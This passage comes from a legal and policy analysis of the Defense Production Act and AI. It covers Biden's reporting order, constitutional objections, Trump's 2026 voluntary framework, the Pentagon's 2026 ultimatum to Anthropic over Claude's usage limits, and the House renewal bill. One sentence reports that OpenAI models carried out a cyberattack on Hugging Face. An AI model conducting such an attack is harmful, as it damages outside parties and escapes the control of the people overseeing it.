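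NTU also saw little proven connection between AI and national defense. It argued that dangerous models were a distant prospect, citing an unclaimed $5 million prize for an AI that could match a Math Olympiad gold medalist. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order, but it has also directed security agencies to use the most advanced models and treated AI as a potential means of attack. It would now be hard to argue that such models have nothing to do with defense.

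NTU wanted Congress to define the Act's permitted uses more narrowly and to promptly approve new interpretations of it. Such a reform could have settled the dispute over reporting by either allowing the requirement or ruling it out.

### Constitutional objections

The main constitutional issue was the separation of powers. Morrison Foerster explained that a president cannot create duties for private companies by order alone and must find the power in the Constitution or a statute. Mehra cited *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. The case shows that judges will decide for themselves whether a president has the authority he claims. But Biden was in a stronger position than Truman because he could point to a statute about collecting information.

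Mehra also thought courts might apply the major questions doctrine and ask for clearer authorization from Congress. She argued that compliance could be expensive and delay products, though she didn't estimate the cost, and noted that states had introduced 694 AI bills in 2024. The BIS figures suggest that reporting alone had little economic significance, but a judge might have given more weight to the political importance of AI. Mehra acknowledged that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to agency rules rather than presidential orders, and she expected them to defer more to a president acting against foreign threats.

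Her requirement of a concrete connection to defense comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court struck down an order President Clinton had issued under a procurement law. The case supports her only indirectly, because the court ruled that the order conflicted with labor law.

NTU complained that the order violated developers' privacy and property rights. The Fourth Amendment gives companies some protection from official inquiries, but in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) the Supreme Court upheld an agency's demand for company reports. The Court required only that the agency have authority for the inquiry, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. A Fourth Amendment challenge would therefore have depended largely on the meaning of section 705.

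Trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, so a company might have sought compensation if officials published its research after promising confidentiality. The confidentiality rule in section 705 reduces that risk but cannot prevent theft. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A company might also have claimed under the First Amendment that the government was forcing it to speak. That claim would probably have been weaker for a confidential factual report than for a warning the company had to publish.

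No court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments. Bullock and colleagues reported in July 2024 that nobody had sued, and Trump revoked the order six months later.

### The voluntary framework of 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to cooperate instead of compelling them to report. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how it works. Security agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's abilities in cyberattack and defense. If those abilities make it a "covered frontier model", the developer can give the government 30 days to examine it before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order gave officials until August 1 to define which models it covered.

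A voluntary framework avoids the argument over section 705, but it gives up some of the information Biden wanted. His order covered biological risks as well as cyberattacks, and officials would have learned about large clusters and planned training long before a model was ready. Under Trump's order, a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service called that a potential gap and warned that 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks in a new model.

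The administration has used compulsion as well as cooperation. In June 2026 it used export controls, not the Defense Production Act, to require Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such action might affect companies' compliance with the new framework.

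## Whether the Act can compel an AI company to supply its technology

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models on terms the company had refused. The power to compel a company to do business with the government comes from section 101, in Title I. Baker argued in 2021 that section 101 was unclear about new contracts and about allocation, and the threat to Anthropic raised both problems.

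### What section 101 leaves open

Section 101(a) lets the president give priority to "performance under contracts or orders" that he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. To assure that priority, he may "require acceptance and performance of such contracts or orders" by anyone he finds capable of performing them. Baker thought lawyers could disagree about whether this lets the president impose a new contract. The word "under" implies that a contract already exists, in which case he can only require a company to do that work first. "Acceptance" suggests that he can also impose a new contract, unless the word refers only to orders placed under an existing one.

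The broader reading seems better on this point. A company does not need to accept a contract it already holds, and the Commerce Department's rules require companies to take rated orders from new customers.

It is harder to say whether the president can order something the company does not make. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a company may refuse an order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. But Baker found that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security seemed to claim the power to order such items on their websites, and he thought Obama's 2012 order tended to support that view. The word "capable" in the statute also supports it, because a company may be capable of making something it has never sold.

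The allocation authority is even less clear, because nobody has tested what the phrase "upon such conditions" allows. Baker joked that this was language "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". He did not consider whether a condition could replace a seller's rules about how customers use its product.

Section 101(b) requires the president to make findings about scarcity and hardship, but only when he uses these powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". Trump and Biden both made these findings for pandemic supplies.

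Section 101(b) requires the findings only when the government uses Title I to control a civilian market. Most of the Pentagon's rated orders do not do that, so the Congressional Research Service overstates the limit when it describes the findings as conditions for any use of Title I. An order for the military's own use of Claude would probably fall outside section 101(b) too, because it would not control a civilian market.

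### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon included the company's usage policy, which ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On Tuesday, February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept.

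AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports several penalties that officials said Anthropic could face. It could lose its contract, the Pentagon could designate it a supply chain risk, marking it as a security danger, or the government could invoke the Act to use its products more freely without its approval. Other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed for classified work as well.

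Anthropic refused. That Friday night, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported. The government does not appear to have issued an order under the Act then or later.

The fullest legal analysis of the threat, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), came out before the deadline and relied heavily on Baker's account of the Act's ambiguities. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that whether the Act could compel Anthropic depended on what the government demanded. It might want faster access to the existing model, the same model without contractual limits on its use, or a model that Anthropic had retrained.

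### Priority access to the existing model

The Pentagon would have had a strong case if it had wanted only to have its requests to Claude processed ahead of other customers'. Rozenshtein calls this kind of priority the Act's "workhorse" and notes that the government already uses it for software and IT services. Anthropic also had a Pentagon contract at the time, so the demand would have met even the narrow reading of "performance under contracts".

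The company's best reply would have been that priority changes the order of its work but not its terms of sale. The regulation supports this, because it normally lets a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. Priority would therefore have given the Pentagon faster access to Claude with the same two prohibitions, and the dispute was not about speed.

### The model without contractual limits

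Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted Claude without the usage policy. The government could argue that this was the same product, since the model's weights and capabilities would not change. Commerce could then override the exception that protects a seller's regular terms. Or the president could use the allocation authority and make removing the limits one of his "conditions".

Anthropic could argue that its restrictions were part of the service it sold. On that view, Claude without them was a new product that the company offered to no one, and the Act does not clearly let the government demand a new product. The argument would be weaker if Anthropic had ever sold the model to another customer without those restrictions.

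Charlie Bullock, who had defended the legality of Biden's reporting duties, said that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government. That seems right if a court looks only at the word "conditions". But allocating something normally means deciding who gets it and how much. The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted permission to use it differently.

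The major questions doctrine would also help Anthropic. Rozenshtein cites the Supreme Court's recent decision against the core of the administration's emergency tariffs as a sign that judges distrust sweeping claims of power based on unclear wording. The government has a better answer under the Act than it would under many other laws, because Congress plainly wrote the Act to let presidents direct parts of the economy. Rozenshtein thinks that answer weakens as a demand moves further from priority access to an existing product.

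### A retrained model

The government might instead have ordered Anthropic to train the safety restrictions out of Claude. Its best textual argument would rest on the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. Retraining could count as such development, and Anthropic was capable of it.

Anthropic would have a much stronger case against a demand to retrain its model without safeguards. A retrained model looks like a new product, so the exception for items a company does not supply may apply. The demand also raises Baker's concern about liability, because a developer forced to remove its own safeguards would have good reason to ask who would pay if the new model caused deaths.

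The closest precedent is a set of cases from 2015 and 2016 in which the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Baker cited the iPhone litigation both as a model for testing the Act in court and as a warning against doing so.

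But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. The Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, so the government would start from a better position than the FBI did. The iPhone cases are more useful as evidence that judges may hesitate to make a company build something that defeats the purpose of its product.

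Anthropic could also invoke the First Amendment. If training a model involves editorial choices, an order to remove its limits on weapons and surveillance might force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that principle extends. The government could reply that it was buying a tool for military use, not asking Anthropic to tell the public anything. Rozenshtein regards the question as unsettled. The free speech argument would be harder to apply to a demand that changed only the contract.

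### The threat as leverage

Bullock expected that if an order had come, Anthropic would have complied under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and immediately asked a court for a temporary restraining order. Judges can sometimes grant one within days. Section 706 of the Act lets federal district courts hear such disputes and issue injunctions.

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. He quoted Baker's remark that potential authority can give the government enough leverage to get results through consultation. But Baker was writing about vaccine supply, where companies and officials broadly wanted the same result. Anthropic objected to the result itself and did not give in to the threat.

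The administration had also undermined its own case. Rozenshtein found it hard to see how Anthropic could be both a supply chain risk and so essential that the government had to compel its cooperation. Trump's ban made this problem worse, because government lawyers defending a later order would have had to explain why the military needed a product that the president had told every agency to stop using.

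### Four views of what should change

Baker wanted Congress to clarify the Act before a crisis. He thought Congress should debate an amendment if the president would not use the allocation authority as written, or if industry would resist it. The Anthropic dispute supports his warning about timing, because the company had three days to decide how to respond to a power that nobody could confidently define.

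Rozenshtein wants Congress to set rules for military AI directly, including rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, because he thinks clarifying the Act would miss the main problem. He argues that with such rules, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and the threat would never have arisen. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, also wants Congress to step in. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarizes his question as whether the executive branch, private vendors or Congress should set the limits on AI in national defense.

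This proposal deals with the cause of the dispute, because a law on autonomous weapons would establish what the military could do with Anthropic's Claude. Baker's work would still be needed, because such a law would not settle whether a president could order a different company to build a model it had never offered.

Two critics at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object to the president's power itself. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes the law as a wartime measure that has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". He faults administrations of both parties for using an ever-wider definition of national defense to subsidize favored industries. Jennifer Huddleston called the threat against Anthropic an overstep by the executive branch. She warned that blacklisting the company would show other firms what the government was willing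 to do to change their products. On this view, clarifying the Act would improve it only if the changes also narrowed it.

Some Democrats also objected to the threat. Warren and Kim argued in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the Act to mobilize resources for emergencies and national security. Elizabeth Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which shares responsibility for renewing the law.

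President Trump sees no need for new controls. In September 2026, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for more government oversight of AI, after OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also argued that restrictions would help China. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported his claim that the Act and existing national security laws already let the government rein in AI threats. Experts warned that nobody had tested these Cold War-era tools on the most advanced models.

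Trump's claim is doubtful under the Act. Title I is mainly for getting companies to supply things, and it gives the president no express power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A president might try to use the allocation authority to divert computing capacity from a training run, but that would rely on the same untested wording. When the administration made Anthropic withdraw a model in June 2026, it used export controls.

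### How the House bill compares with Baker's list

H.R. 7688, the bill to renew the Act, reached the House on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The committee approved an amended version seven weeks later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) addresses some of Baker's twelve issues but not those at the center of the Anthropic dispute.

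| Baker's issue | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| New contracts | Leave the wording on "performance under contracts" and "acceptance" alone |
| Universities | Require new regulations within 360 days, without mentioning universities |
| Talent | Set up executive reserve units in at least three departments, with rules on pay and conflicts of interest |
| Surveys | Limit requests to "necessary" information, protect sensitive personal data and raise the maximum fine to $100,000 |
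| Allocation | Limit control of civilian markets, but keep "upon such conditions" |
| Liability | Make no change of substance |
| Conflicts with other laws | Let officials waive "relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies |
| Voluntary agreements | Remove some procedural steps |
| Procurement | Use the same waiver and create an online guide for companies |
| Pricing | Set no rule for compelled orders |
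| Transparency | Require annual lists of ratings and allocations, a searchable description of awards and testimony to Congress |
| Litigation | Send civil challenges only to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

The bill would strike "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president could issue an order only if he considered it necessary. This would narrow his authority, but a court might still defer to his judgment, because the test would remain what he "deems" necessary.

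The emergency requirement is also narrower than the Congressional Research Service's summary suggests. The bill places it in section 101(b) rather than across Title I, so it would apply only when the president wanted to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He would then need a declared emergency or disaster, and the controls could last no more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. A president could still claim priority access to cloud computing for the military without declaring an emergency, and could still threaten a company as Hegseth threatened Anthropic.

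Baker would probably be happiest with the provisions on talent and transparency. The bill would also make the national security adviser the nonvoting chair of the committee that coordinates use of the Act, which is close to his suggestion to give the National Security Council a larger role. But it mentions AI only as one of the fields that a new subcommittee on emerging technology should consider. Most of the new reports would be annual, although Baker had asked for faster reporting in emergencies.

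The change to litigation could make a challenge harder for a company in Anthropic's position, which would have to go straight to an appeals court. Judges there normally review decisions and do not hear evidence for the first time. As of August 2026, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

### When the Act expires

Congress has renewed the Act only for short periods since 2025. Most of it expired on September 30 of that year and remained lapsed until November, when Congress renewed it to January 30, 2026. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that the annual defense authorization act, passed in December 2025, extended it to September 2026.

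Phillips reported on September 18, 2026, that the Act was set to expire in December. The date is probably December 11. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, gave that expiration date for a cybersecurity law in the September funding package, and Congress often sets the same date for all the expiring laws in such a package. As of December 5, Congress does not appear to have extended the Act again.

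If the Act lapsed, the president would lose the powers in Titles I and III. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), four sections would survive: 104 (restrictions on wage and price controls), 707 (liability), 708 (voluntary agreements) and 721 (foreign investment).

Section 705 is less certain to remain in force during a lapse. Its own wording gives it two more years, but the Congressional Research Service does not list it among the provisions that would continue. An administration that surveyed AI companies during a lapse could therefore expect them to question whether it still had the authority.
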